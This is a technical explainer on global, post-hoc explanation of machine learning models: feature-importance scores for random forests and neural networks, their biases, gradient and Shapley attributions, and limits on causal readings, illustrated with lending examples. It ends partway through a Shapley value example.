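# Explaining a trained model across a whole dataset: feature importance, significance tests, visualisation and outlier analysis

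## What it means to explain a model across a dataset

A dataset-level explanation summarises what a machine learning model has learned, based on its behaviour over many examples. It differs from an explanation of a single prediction, such as why a model turned down one applicant or flagged one scan. A summary computed after training, without changing the model, is a post-hoc explanation. Scientists use dataset-level explanations to look for patterns in their data, and engineers use them to check their models.

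Here, a model is a function that takes facts about a case, called features, and returns a prediction. A lender's model might take an applicant's income, postcode and requested amount, and return the probability that the applicant will default. Training is the search for a function whose predictions fit the lender's records of old loans. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Under squared error, a predicted default probability of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04 if the borrower repays and 0.64 if she defaults.

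A flexible model can nearly memorise its training data, so a low loss on those data is weak evidence that it will predict new cases well. The lender therefore holds some records out of training and measures the loss on them. This check can still mislead if the held-out records are unrepresentative. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) point out in *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* that test cases must resemble the population of interest, and that a good result on one hospital's patients may not carry over to another's.

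Two features are correlated when the value of one gives some information about the value of the other. For example, postcode and income are correlated because people with similar incomes tend to live near each other. Correlated features cause many of the problems in explaining models.

### One prediction or many

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish local from global interpretability. Knowing why a bank rejected a particular loan application is local, while knowing which features govern galaxy formation in general is global. They suggest that people need global interpretability for scientific understanding or detecting bias, and local interpretability when someone is owed a justification.

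In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) say that global explanations describe how a model behaves on average for a given dataset. They divide these explanations into feature importance, which ranks features by how relevant they were to the predictions, and feature effect, which describes how the predicted outcome changes as a feature changes. For example, if postcode ranks second in importance in a lender's risk model, the lender still needs the feature effect to see which postcodes raise the predicted risk.

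A single score for the whole dataset averages over differences between groups. Postcode, for example, might matter a great deal for applicants with no credit history and hardly at all for everyone else. Murdoch and colleagues concede that scores for single predictions can carry much more information for this reason. But nobody can read a hundred thousand individual explanations, and it is easy to miss a pattern across them by looking at only a few. Researchers sometimes compute the individual scores and average them into a global one.

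### Four groups of methods and two tests

Murdoch and colleagues sort dataset-level methods into four groups. One group scores the importance of features and of interactions between them. Features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another. For example, a large loan may be risky only when the borrower's income is low. In their example from fruit-fly genetics, researchers trained random forests (large collections of decision trees) and looked for features that repeatedly appeared together along the trees' decision paths. The method identified interactions between genes with 80% accuracy.

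Statistical importances add a measure of confidence to the score, such as a p-value. In the lawsuit over race in Harvard's admissions, for example, an early analysis by the university's research office found a coefficient of −0.418 for being Asian and not low income, with a p-value below 0.001. When Harvard's expert later accounted for certain other variables, the effect of race on Asian applicants was no longer significant. Murdoch and colleagues call the analyses on both sides flawed, because significance in such a regression establishes association at best.

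Their other two groups are visualisations and the analysis of trends and outliers in predictions. Visualisations include plots of a model's behaviour and feature visualisation, in which a researcher synthesises an image that strongly activates one neuron. Analysing trends and outliers means examining the spread of predictions and errors rather than only the average accuracy. A lender might find that the worst errors are concentrated among the self-employed, or that some apparent errors are loans that a clerk recorded wrongly.

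The grouping is a useful overview, but it is a little untidy because a p-value is attached to a score and is hardly a separate kind of explanation.

A model's predictive accuracy is already fixed once it is trained, so Murdoch and colleagues propose two other criteria for judging an explanation of it. Descriptive accuracy is how well the explanation captures the relationships the model learned. Relevancy is whether it gives a particular audience insight into the problem they care about. An explanation can meet one criterion and fail the other. A printout of every weight in a neural network is perfectly accurate but useless to a loan officer, who may be satisfied by a simple story about prudent borrowers even if it is false. The right explanation also depends on the audience, so a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may want different, though consistent, accounts of the same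 genomic model.

Descriptive accuracy is hard to measure because there is no ground truth for what a complicated model has learned. According to Murdoch and colleagues, researchers often rely on a few cherry-picked explanations that seem reasonable and that nobody can refute. A better test is a simulation in which the researcher invents a rule, generates data from it, trains a model until it predicts almost perfectly, and checks whether the explanation recovers the rule. The strongest evidence of relevancy is that somebody used the method to solve a real problem.

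Explaining a model does not correct its mistakes. If the model fits poorly, a faithful explanation describes those mistakes, and a reader who takes it as a description of the world will draw wrong conclusions.

### Three meanings of "important"

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a data scientist who wants to know what drives bicycle rentals. She has 731 daily records with 12 features, and a random forest that explains about 90% of the variance in test data. She computes two standard importance scores. Permutation importance measures how much the loss rises when one feature's values are shuffled. The other score is computed by retraining the model without the feature. Both rank temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since records began among the top six features, but in different orders.

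Both calculations are correct, but the two scores measure different things that are both called "importance". Practitioners get little help in choosing an explanation method. Ewald and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners chose mostly on superficial grounds, such as the year of publication or whether the output matched what they already believed.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, clear up much of the confusion by asking what it would mean for a feature to have no importance. Three of their answers matter most here, and postcode is a good feature to try them on. The New Daily (2022) reported that an Australian credit reporting agency had begun to count applicants' postcodes towards their credit scores, and MPA, a mortgage trade publication, identified the agency as Equifax in *Equifax is now using postcodes in its credit rating decisions*.

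- Use by the model. Postcode is unimportant if the model's output never depends on it: f(postcode, rest) = g(rest) for every possible applicant, where f is the trained model and g is some function of the other features alone.
- Predictive value. Postcode is unimportant if the best model without it has the same expected loss as the best model with it. "Best" means best within whatever family of models the analyst allows.
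- Causal effect. Postcode is unimportant if moving people would leave their outcomes alone: P(default | do(postcode = North)) = P(default | do(postcode = South)). The "do" notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that somebody sets the value, as opposed to merely observing it.

In an invented town, half the borrowers have high incomes and default 5% of the time, and the other half have low incomes and default 25% of the time. Only income affects default. Half the borrowers live in North, where 80% have high incomes, and half live in South, where 20% do.

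A lender that never asks about income can use postcode as a proxy for it when predicting default. Its best model predicts a 9% default rate for North and 21% for South, with an average squared error of 0.1239. Without postcode, it could only predict 15% for everybody, and the error would rise to 0.1275. The increase is small because most of the uncertainty about any one borrower remains either way. Although postcode improves the predictions, moving a borrower from South to North would not change her chance of default if her income stayed the same.

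Suppose the lender also records income, and its training procedure produces a model that averages the default rate for the borrower's income with the rate for her postcode. The model predicts a 13% risk for a high earner in South, whose true risk is 5%. Its error is 0.1191, while a model trained on income alone reaches 0.1175, the lowest error possible even with both features. Postcode therefore has no predictive value once income is known, but the model still depends on it, which disadvantages high earners in South.

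Even if that dependence doesn't matter statistically, it should concern the lender's lawyers. In remarks quoted by MPA, Lyria Bennett Moses, who directs a technology law centre at the University of New South Wales, warned that postcodes often correlate with ethnicity, so scoring by postcode risks discrimination by proxy.

Predictive value also depends on which other features are available. In the invented town, postcode predicts default on its own but adds nothing when income is also available. Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor with several biomarkers who might ask whether a particular biomarker is associated with a disease, whether measuring it is necessary for the best prediction, or whether some chosen set of the others could replace it. Answering all three questions requires a different score for each.

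In *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, Catav, Fu and colleagues (2020) distinguish explaining a model from explaining nature. If several genes are expressed together and carry the same information about a disease, a scientist will count them as equally important. But an engineer checking a model that uses only one of them wants the explanation to identify that gene.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show that the two aims can lead to conflicting explanations. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and deliberately left out body mass index. They then explained it with Shapley values, which use a rule from game theory to divide credit among the features. One version of the rule gave body mass index no credit. Another, which takes account of correlations in the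 data, gave it some, although the model had never received it. The second result is wrong as a description of how the model uses features, but reasonable as a guide to where information on mortality can be found.

### What causal claims need

Post-hoc methods can address whether a model uses a feature and whether that feature has predictive value. They cannot by themselves establish that the feature affects the outcome, because a model learns from associations in the data. Murdoch and colleagues state that these methods do not distinguish causal from non-causal relationships, and that an analyst can at most treat the relationships found as candidates for causal analysis and experiment.

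The mistake can be dangerous. Murdoch and colleagues describe a study of 14,199 pneumonia patients in which a model, simple enough for researchers to read directly, had learned that asthma goes with a lower risk of death. This was true in the records because the hospitals had treated asthmatic patients aggressively and the treatment worked. Anyone who used the model to decide whom to admit would have given asthmatics lower priority.

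Errors occur in the other direction too, because a feature that adds no predictive value to the others can still be the one worth acting on. Suppose that losing a job lowers income, and that job loss leads to default only through lower income. Once the model has income, employment status adds nothing to the prediction, yet changing it would change the outcome. Raskutti and colleagues give the same structure in abstract form.

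Raskutti and colleagues give three conditions for a causal reading. They prove that, under these conditions, a feature's association with the outcome, ignoring the other features, is zero exactly when its causal effect is zero. In the postcode case, the first condition is that chance must decide where people live, regardless of their prospects. Second, the outcome observed for someone living in North must be the one she would have had if somebody had placed her there. Third, every postcode under comparison must have a real chance of being assigned. Ordinary loan records fail the first condition, because people choose their homes from those they can afford.

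Researchers can sometimes get closer to the causal effect of place by following people who move. Keys, Mahoney and Yang (2020), in *What Determines Consumer Financial Distress?*, followed people who moved between regions of the United States with persistently different levels of financial distress. After a move, people's rates of default and of debts in collection converged only weakly towards those of the new region, which suggests that place is not the main cause of the regional differences. For personal bankruptcy, they found a sizeable effect of place, consistent with differences in local law. A lender's model might give location the same importance score whether it was predicting default or bankruptcy.

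### Where researchers disagree

Researchers disagree about what a dataset-level summary should describe. Some want scores for the features that one trained model relies on. Others want the scores to estimate a fact about the population behind the data, using the model as a stand-in for that population, and many statisticians would add that a score is of little use without an error rate. Still others prefer inspection to ranking, and look at plots of how predictions change with a feature, pictures of what neurons respond to, or the cases that the model gets wrong.

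Researchers disagree about how to share credit among correlated features, and about whether to trust one model's feature ranking when an equally accurate model might produce a different one. They also disagree about whether pictures of neurons show what the neurons do. The most practical dispute is whether any of these summaries help people find a model's faults.

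## Importance as a property of the trained model: scores for random forests

A lender that uses a model to approve loans has a practical reason to ask which features the model relies on, whether or not those features have any predictive value. People who ask this question are studying the trained model itself, so they judge an importance score by what Murdoch and colleagues call its descriptive accuracy.

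Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in their paper on the software package *xplainfi*, define "model importance" as how a single fitted model, held fixed, uses each feature to predict. They distinguish this from a feature's importance to a training procedure, which may produce models that use the features differently each time it runs on a fresh sample, and from the feature's importance in the process that generated the data.

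Random forests are a natural place to start, because they predict well and nobody can read them.

### How a forest works

A decision tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, each about one feature, such as whether income is below 30,000. Training starts with all the cases in one group, the root node. The algorithm tries every available cut on every feature and keeps the one that makes the two resulting groups most uniform in their outcomes. It then splits each of those groups the same way, stopping when a group is very small or all its members have the same outcome. The answers for a new case lead to a final group, called a leaf, and the tree predicts that leaf's average outcome or its most common class.

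A single tree is easy to follow but unstable, since a small change in the training data can change its splits. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, grew many trees and combined their predictions, by voting when the outcome is a class and by averaging when it is a number. Each tree trains on a bootstrap sample, which is the same size as the original data but drawn with replacement, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. At each node, the algorithm considers only a small random selection of the features. Both steps make the trees differ, and their errors partly cancel. On a German credit data set with 1,000 borrowers, the individual trees in Breiman's forest misclassified 33.3% of cases on average, while the forest misclassified 24.4%.

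Each bootstrap sample leaves out about a third of the cases. These out-of-bag cases serve as a test set for the tree trained on that sample.

### Impurity importance

The impurity of a node measures how mixed its outcomes are. When the outcomes are classes, the usual measure is Gini impurity, which is one minus the sum of the squared class proportions. It equals the chance that two outcomes drawn at random from the node, with replacement, differ. Impurity importance scores each feature by how much its splits reduce impurity.

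Suppose a node holds ten borrowers, five who defaulted and five who repaid. A split on income sends four defaulters and no repayers to one side, and one defaulter and five repayers to the other.

- Impurity before the split: 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5.
- Impurity of the group with four defaulters: 1 − (1² + 0²) = 0.
- Impurity of the group with one defaulter and five repayers: 1 − ((1/6)² + (5/6)²) = 0.278.
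- Average impurity after the split, weighted by group size: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.278 = 0.167.
- Decrease: 0.5 − 0.167 = 0.333.

If these ten borrowers are the tree's whole sample, income gets a score of 0.333. Suppose the last defaulter asked for a larger loan than the other five borrowers in her group. A split on loan size separates her from them and removes the remaining impurity of 0.278. Only six of the ten borrowers reach that node, so loan size gets a score of 0.6 × 0.278 = 0.167.

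For a whole forest, the calculation adds up these weighted decreases within each tree and averages over the trees:

MDI(k) = (1/T) × Σ over trees Σ over nodes t that split on feature k of (N(t)/n) × Δ(t)

Here MDI stands for mean decrease in impurity, T is the number of trees, N(t) is the number of cases at node t, n is the number of cases in the tree's sample, and Δ(t) is the decrease in impurity. Because each decrease is weighted by the node's share of the sample, the income split above would add only 0.017 if its ten borrowers were part of a sample of 200. For numerical outcomes, variance replaces Gini impurity.

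The training algorithm already computes these decreases to choose its splits, so the score takes almost no extra computation. This score is the default importance measure for forests in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, which may explain some of its popularity.

### Permutation importance

Breiman proposed a different score, which measures how the predictions change when a feature is made useless, without looking inside the trees. The procedure for a forest is as follows.

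1. Classify every case by a vote among only those trees that did not train on it, and record the error rate.
2. Choose a feature. For each tree, shuffle that feature's values among the tree's out-of-bag cases and leave all other features alone.
3. Run the altered cases down the same tree and save its votes.
4. Combine the saved votes for each case and compute the new error rate.
5. Take the rise in the error rate as the feature's importance.

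Apart from the use of out-of-bag cases, nothing in this procedure requires a forest. Any model will do, along with some test data and a loss. Burk and colleagues write the general version as

PFI(j) = E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

where L is the loss, Y the outcome, f the trained model, X̃ⱼ the shuffled feature and X₋ⱼ all the other features. The model stays fixed throughout.

The table below shows one shuffle for a model that predicts a default risk of 0.8 when income is below 30,000 and 0.2 otherwise. Incomes are in thousands.

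| Borrower | Defaulted | Income | Predicted risk | Squared error | Shuffled income | New predicted risk | New squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 20 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| B | yes | 25 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 60 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| C | yes | 35 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| D | no | 40 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 25 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| E | no | 60 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 35 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Mean | | | | 0.16 | | | 0.40 |

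The loss rises from 0.16 to 0.40, so this shuffle gives income an importance of 0.24. Another shuffle, with incomes in the order 60, 20, 25, 35, 40, would leave the mean loss at 0.16 and give an importance of zero. The average importance over all 120 possible orders is 0.192. Because the score varies between shuffles, Burk and colleagues advise repeating the shuffle and averaging the results. Postcode would score zero every time, since this model never uses it.

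Breiman tried the score on the voting records of 435 members of Congress, with their votes on 16 issues as features and their party as the outcome. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the forest's error. A forest trained on that issue alone had a test error of 4.3%, about the same as a forest trained on all 16.

The scores are harder to interpret in his diabetes example, which has 768 records and eight features. Feature 2 had by far the highest score, followed by features 8 and 6. A forest with only feature 2 misclassified 29.7% of test cases. Adding feature 8 lowered the error only to 29.4%, while adding the lower-ranked feature 6 instead lowered it to 26.4%. Feature 8 helped so little because it carries some of the same information as feature 2. Breiman asks the reader to imagine two identical features. The forest will split on each about equally often, so shuffling either one increases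 the error by about the same amount, yet a forest that already has one gains nothing from the other. The two equal scores describe the forest correctly, but they are a poor guide to which measurements a clinic could stop taking.

A model can also rely heavily on a feature that has no association with the outcome by itself. Ewald and colleagues give the example of two independent coin flips and an outcome that is 1 exactly when the coins differ. Neither coin alone gives any information about the outcome, but a model that uses both predicts it perfectly. Shuffling either coin's values makes that model's predictions no better than chance.

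Correlated features also cause problems, because shuffling one of them produces combinations of values absent from the training data. An important feature can also score low when others carry the same information, as *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) points out. Neither forest score comes with an error rate, though statisticians have developed selection methods, such as *ShadowVIMP*, to provide one.

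### The bias towards features with many split points

Biologists began using both scores to choose genes and markers for further study. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, tested whether the scores suited this purpose on simulated data for which they knew the right answer. Each data set had 120 cases, a yes-or-no outcome and five features, one continuous and four categorical with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories.

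In one version, the outcome was a coin flip unrelated to any feature, so all five features should have scored alike. Over 1,000 simulated data sets, the average impurity importance was much higher for the continuous feature and the features with many categories. In the other version, the outcome depended only on the two-category feature. At the strongest setting, the outcome was positive 30% of the time in one category and 70% in the other. Even then, impurity importance failed to single out that feature, whose average score was only slightly higher than in the coin-flip version.

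The main cause is that some features offer more ways to split a node than others. A feature with two categories allows only one split, one with four unordered categories allows seven, and a continuous measurement on 120 cases allows 119. The algorithm keeps the best split, and the best of 119 useless splits will usually look better than a single useless one. Strobl and colleagues compare this to running many statistical tests and reporting the best result.

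Impurity importance scores each split on the same cases that the algorithm used to choose it, so this kind of luck does more harm than it would if the scores came from fresh cases. Growing the tree fully adds to the problem, because the importances then always add up to the full impurity at the root. In the ten-borrower example, the two scores add up to that impurity, 0.5, and would do so even if income and loan size were random numbers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, point out that the same is true of variance. When every feature is noise, the importances in a fully grown tree still add up to the full variance of the outcomes in its sample, and the features with the most split points tend to get the credit.

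Strobl and colleagues found that the bootstrap was a second cause. Drawing cases with replacement leaves some out and repeats others, which exaggerates chance associations in the data, especially for features with many categories. To show this, they ran chi-squared tests on unrelated variables. The p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the original samples, as they should be, but shifted towards zero in the bootstrap samples.

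Permutation importance did better, scoring useless features close to zero on average. But the scores of useless features with many categories varied so much that one of them could easily come top in a single run. When the outcome was positive 45% of the time in one category of the true feature and 55% in the other, that feature came top in 19% of runs, no better than picking one of the five features at random. When the rates were 40% and 60%, it came top in 41% of runs.

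Strobl and colleagues recommend a different kind of forest as a remedy. At each node it chooses a feature by a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories, and its trees train on samples drawn without replacement. The two success rates rose to 37% and 73%, although with the weaker signal the method still missed the true feature most of the time.

If the aim is to explain the trained model, the preference for many-valued features may not be a bias. The forests did split on the useless features, and this made their predictions worse. At the strongest setting, the standard forest misclassified 40% of new cases and the alternative forest 34%, while the best possible rule would have misclassified 30%. A high score for the 20-category feature is therefore partly an accurate description of a bad forest. It does not mean that the feature improves predictions, because the splits that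 produced the score do not help with new cases.

Permutation importance can also understate how much a forest relies on a feature. If a feature is unrelated to the outcome and to the other features, shuffling it only swaps one set of random values for another. The error on new cases stays the same on average, so the score is about zero, even though the forest's prediction for a particular borrower may well depend on that feature. A permutation score of zero for postcode therefore does not prove that a lender's model never uses it.

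### Scoring on cases the tree has not seen

Useless features still receive credit when the impurity decreases are recomputed by running the out-of-bag cases down each tree. Li and colleagues explain that this happens because a split can never raise the average impurity of the cases that pass through it, whichever cases they are.

They start from a different expression for the score. When a borrower passes through a split, the average outcome in her group changes. In the ten-borrower example, with a default counted as 1 and a repayment as 0, the split on income moves the average for the four low earners from 0.5 to 1, a change of +0.5, and for the other six from 0.5 to 0.167, a change of −0.333. Income's contribution to a borrower's prediction is the sum of these changes over all the income splits on her path. Li and colleagues prove that impurity importance, with variance as the impurity,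 equals the average of contribution times outcome over the training cases, which amounts to a covariance. For the income split, this gives (4 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.333)/10 = 0.167, half the earlier figure of 0.333 because variance is half of Gini impurity for a yes-or-no outcome.

Their corrected score, MDI-oob, takes the same average over the out-of-bag cases. Those cases were not used to choose the splits, so a split that looked useful only by chance adds roughly zero on average, and the score can be negative.

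Li and colleagues tested MDI-oob on a simulation designed to be hard for impurity importance. It had 1,000 cases and 50 features with between 2 and 51 distinct values, and the five features that mattered were all among the ten with the fewest values. They measured success by the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen true feature outscores a randomly chosen useless one, so guessing would give 0.5. With fully grown trees and a yes-or-no outcome, the AUC was 0.12 for ordinary impurity importance, 0.18 for the naive out-of-bag version, 0.76 for MDI-oob and 0.49 for permutation importance. They suggest that permutation importance scored low because the forest predicted so poorly that shuffling a true feature made little difference to its accuracy. With a very noisy numerical outcome, MDI-oob had an AUC of only 0.52.

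Shallower trees also help. Li and colleagues show that if the useless features are independent of the true ones, the expected total importance of the useless features is at most a constant times d × log(np)/m, where d is the depth of the deepest tree, m the smallest leaf size, n the number of cases and p the number of features. Raising the minimum leaf size from 1 case to 100 lifted ordinary impurity importance from 0.12 to 0.63 in the same test.

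Other researchers had tried to estimate the bias from the scores of artificial useless features added to the data, and then subtract it. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, introduced a correction of this type that is almost as fast to compute as the uncorrected score. This correction reached 0.56 in Li and colleagues' test with fully grown trees.

### MDI+

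Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*, rebuild the score from a proof that a tree is equivalent to a linear regression in which each split supplies one variable. A feature's impurity importance in a tree, divided by the variance of the outcomes, is therefore the R², or share of variance explained, of predictions that use only the splits on that feature. In the ten-borrower tree, income has an R² of 0.67 and loan size 0.33. These add up to 1, a perfect fit, which the tree achieved by memorising the ten people. The result makes the flaw in impurity importance easy to see, because the score is an R² computed on training data, which few analysts would trust.

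Their alternative, MDI+, changes each part of that regression.

1. It adds the original feature to the split variables, because a tree can only approximate a smooth trend by a series of steps.
2. It fits the regression to all the cases with a penalty on large coefficients, and allows other forms of regression where they suit the outcome better, such as logistic regression for classes.
3. It predicts each case from one feature's variables alone, with the others set to their averages and with coefficients that approximate a fit without that case.
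4. It compares these predictions with the true outcomes, by R² or another measure, and averages the result over the trees.

Agarwal and colleagues report that, in simulations based on real data, MDI+ identified the features that mattered better than other methods did, often by more than 10% over its closest competitor. Their ensemble of regressions, RF+, also had a higher average R² on test data than an ordinary forest in 23 of 24 regression tasks. *Local MDI+* (2025) extends the approach to single predictions.

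MDI+ describes RF+, which makes different predictions from the forest that supplied the splits. Agarwal and colleagues say they want scores that reflect the population behind the data and do not merely describe an algorithm. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes MDI+ less suited to explaining a particular forest, as a lender must when auditing the one it uses.

### Adding noise to the categories

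In *Just add noise*, Li and Melikechi (2026) change the data instead of the score. They consider an outcome that is the sum of a continuous feature, a two-valued feature and random noise, each with a variance of 1. The two features are equally important, but in fully grown trees the continuous feature's share of the impurity importance approaches two thirds as the sample grows. Once a branch has split on the two-valued feature, it cannot split on it again, so it can fit the noise only by splitting on the continuous feature. The continuous feature's importance therefore includes both its own effect and the noise.

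Their remedy is to code each category as a whole number and add a tiny random amount to it, between −0.0001 and 0.0001, before training. The two-valued feature then has as many split points as the continuous one, and each receives half of the importance. This corrects the ranking, but useless features still score above zero because they get credit for fitting noise.

In simulations with 25 continuous and 25 two-valued features, adding noise raised the AUC of a standard forest from 0.80 to 0.94 in the simplest setting. The type of forest that Strobl and colleagues recommend scored 0.92. The gap was much larger on real data from 306 bladder cancer patients, where the features were age, cancer stage and 423 measurements of microRNA (small RNA molecules). Doctors know that stage predicts survival, so it should rank near the top. Over 50 runs, its median rank was 36 in the standard forest, 40.5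 in the recommended type and 1 after adding noise. This result may overstate the method's benefit, because it comes from a single data set, the one that prompted the work.

A test on seven other data sets is more persuasive. Li and Melikechi added a shuffled, and therefore useless, copy of every feature, then ran a selection procedure designed to keep false picks to 10%. In the German credit data, the procedure picked an average of 6.7 of the 20 copies when it used a standard forest's scores, and none when it used scores from a forest trained with the added noise. The noise had almost no effect on prediction error across 51 data sets. It also made little difference to the rankings from XGBoost, which builds its trees one after another.

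This repair requires adding noise before training, so it can't help explain a forest that a lender already uses. MDI-oob can score such a forest without retraining, provided the lender still has the training data and can tell which cases each tree left out.

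## Importance as a property of the trained model: scores for neural networks and for any model

Impurity importance is possible because each split in a tree uses a single feature, so an analyst can add up the reductions in impurity from that feature's splits. A neural network has no such splits. All the features enter the same sums, and training adjusts every weight in small steps that can't be attributed to any single feature.

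A simple network has one input per feature, a layer of hidden units and an output. Each hidden unit multiplies the features by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through an activation function. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' values. ReLU, a common activation function, keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* points out that if the activation functions were linear, the network would reduce to a linear regression, and an analyst could read each feature's contribution from its coefficient. With nonlinear activation functions, no single coefficient gives a feature's contribution.

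### Scores from the weights

Garson's algorithm, from 1991, ranks features by the size of their weights. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, a paper on processing plant material, gives the formula, which has four steps.

1. Drop the signs of all the weights.
2. At each hidden unit, divide each feature's weight by the sum of all the feature weights going into that unit.
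3. Multiply the result by the weight from the hidden unit to the output.
4. Add up each feature's results over the hidden units, and rescale the totals so that they sum to one.

The connection-weight method keeps the signs of the weights. For each input, it multiplies each input-to-hidden weight by the matching hidden-to-output weight and adds up the products. The method could be applied, for example, to a network that scores a borrower's risk from her income and loan size, both scaled so that zero is the average.

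| | Weight from income | Weight from loan size | Weight to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden unit 2 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

At both hidden units, income has two thirds of the total absolute weight and loan size one third, so Garson's algorithm gives income a score of 0.67 and loan size 0.33. The connection-weight score for income is (−2 × 1) + (−2 × −1) = 0, and for loan size it is (1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) = 2.

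If the activation functions are linear, the connection-weight scores are exactly right. The two hidden units pass on opposite effects of income, which cancel, so the output is twice the loan size. Garson's algorithm takes absolute values, which removes the cancellation, so it assigns most of the importance to income even though income has no effect. R Documentation's *Variable importance using connection weights* warns of this problem.

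With ReLU, the same weights produce a different model. For a borrower with an income of −1, increasing the loan size from −1 to 1 raises the output from −2 to 2. For a borrower with an income of 1, the output is zero at either loan size. Income now matters a great deal because it determines whether loan size has any effect, but its connection-weight score is still zero.

Both methods also ignore the constants. The same documentation page gives sample weights for another network with two inputs and two hidden units, where the inputs' connection-weight scores are −0.93 and −0.21. But one hidden unit has a constant of 13.12. With the usual S-shaped activation function, which levels off at 0 and 1, that unit's value is almost exactly 1 for any ordinary input. The inputs therefore affect the output almost entirely through the other hidden unit, where their weights are similar, −0.19 and −0.16.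 This makes the two inputs about equally influential, although one score is more than four times the other.

Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, tested the methods that ecologists were using. An earlier comparison of eight methods had used real ecological data, whose true importances are unknown, so they simulated data with numerical relationships they had set. They then measured how closely each method's ranking matched the true one. The connection-weight method had an average similarity of 0.92, and the others ranged from 0.28 to 0.74. It was also the only method that consistently ranked all the features correctly, while others identified only the first few or none. Garson's algorithm, then the most popular method in ecology, performed worst.

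Olden and colleagues' conclusion that their result generalises to other data seems too strong, because the terms in the score can easily cancel. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of a feature using two ReLU units with input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1. The output depends only on this feature, yet the feature's connection-weight score is zero.

### Averaging gradients over a dataset

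The gradient of a prediction with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For a network with one hidden layer, it is

∂y/∂xᵢ = Σ over hidden units h of v(h) × s(h) × w(h, i)

where w(h, i) is the weight from feature i to hidden unit h, v(h) is the weight from that unit to the output, and s(h) is the slope of the activation function at the unit's current total. If every slope is 1, this is the connection-weight score. The slopes depend on the constants and on the case, so the gradient takes account of both, but an analyst gets a different value for each case and has to summarise them.

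Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2022), in *NeuralSens*, show how much the choice of summary matters. They drew three features, X1, X2 and X3, from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and simulated an outcome equal to X1² − 0.5 × X2 plus a little noise, so X3 was irrelevant. They then trained a network with ten hidden units on all three features.

| Feature | Mean gradient | Standard deviation | Root mean square |
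|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | −0.005 | 1.945 | 1.945 |
| X2 | −0.486 | 0.067 | 0.490 |
| X3 | −0.003 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

X1 has the largest effect of the three variables, but its mean gradient makes it look as irrelevant as X3. Raising X1 raises the outcome when X1 is positive and lowers it when X1 is negative, so the gradients cancel when averaged. Squaring the gradients or taking their absolute values before averaging ranks X1 first.

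These unsigned averages don't show the direction of an effect or whether that direction changes. X1 would get much the same score if the outcome rose by 1.945 for every unit of X1. Pizarroso and colleagues give a real example, daily electricity demand in Madrid. Demand falls as temperature rises in winter, when people are heating their homes, and rises with temperature in summer, when they are cooling them. An unsigned average would show a grid operator that temperature matters, but not that its effect reverses.

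They suggest reading the mean and standard deviation together. If both are near zero, the feature has no effect, and if only the standard deviation is near zero, the effect is linear. They take a larger standard deviation as a sign of a non-linear effect, though an interaction would also produce one. For example, if a model multiplies income by loan size, its output changes linearly with income for any given loan size, but the slope depends on the loan size.

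Gradients have other limitations as importance scores. They depend on units, so recording income in thousands makes its gradient a thousand times larger. Pizarroso and colleagues advise normalising the features first. Gradients also measure only the effect of small changes. If a model uses only income, and its predicted risk drops in a single step at 30,000, the gradient is zero for almost every borrower. Decision trees and forests also have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because their predictions change only in steps.

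Some methods handle larger changes by comparing each case with a reference input. For each feature, Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature. The resulting scores, or attributions, add up to the difference between the two predictions. But averaging attributions over a dataset can also cancel effects. In the formula X1² − 0.5 × X2, with a reference of zero for both features, X1's attribution is X1² and X2's is −0.5 × X2. Over the dataset these average 1 and 0, so this time X2 seems not to matter.

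The choice of attribution method also affects the result. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every method rests on assumptions, such as the choice of reference, and that researchers should report these assumptions along with the scores.

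### Shapley values

In game theory, Shapley values divide a group's winnings among its players. When explaining a model, we can treat its features as the players and a prediction as the winnings. The method reveals the features one at a time, credits each with the change it causes in the prediction, and averages these credits over every possible order. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works for both forests and networks.

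Suppose that incomes and loan sizes in the ReLU network above are independent and each equally likely to be −1 or 1. The average output is then zero. One borrower has a low income and a large loan, and her output is 2. If an analyst knew only her income, the expected output would still be zero, because the outputs for large and small loans would cancel. If he knew only her loan size, the expected output would be 1.

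- Income first: income gets 0 and loan size gets 2.
- Loan size first: loan size gets 1 and income gets 1.

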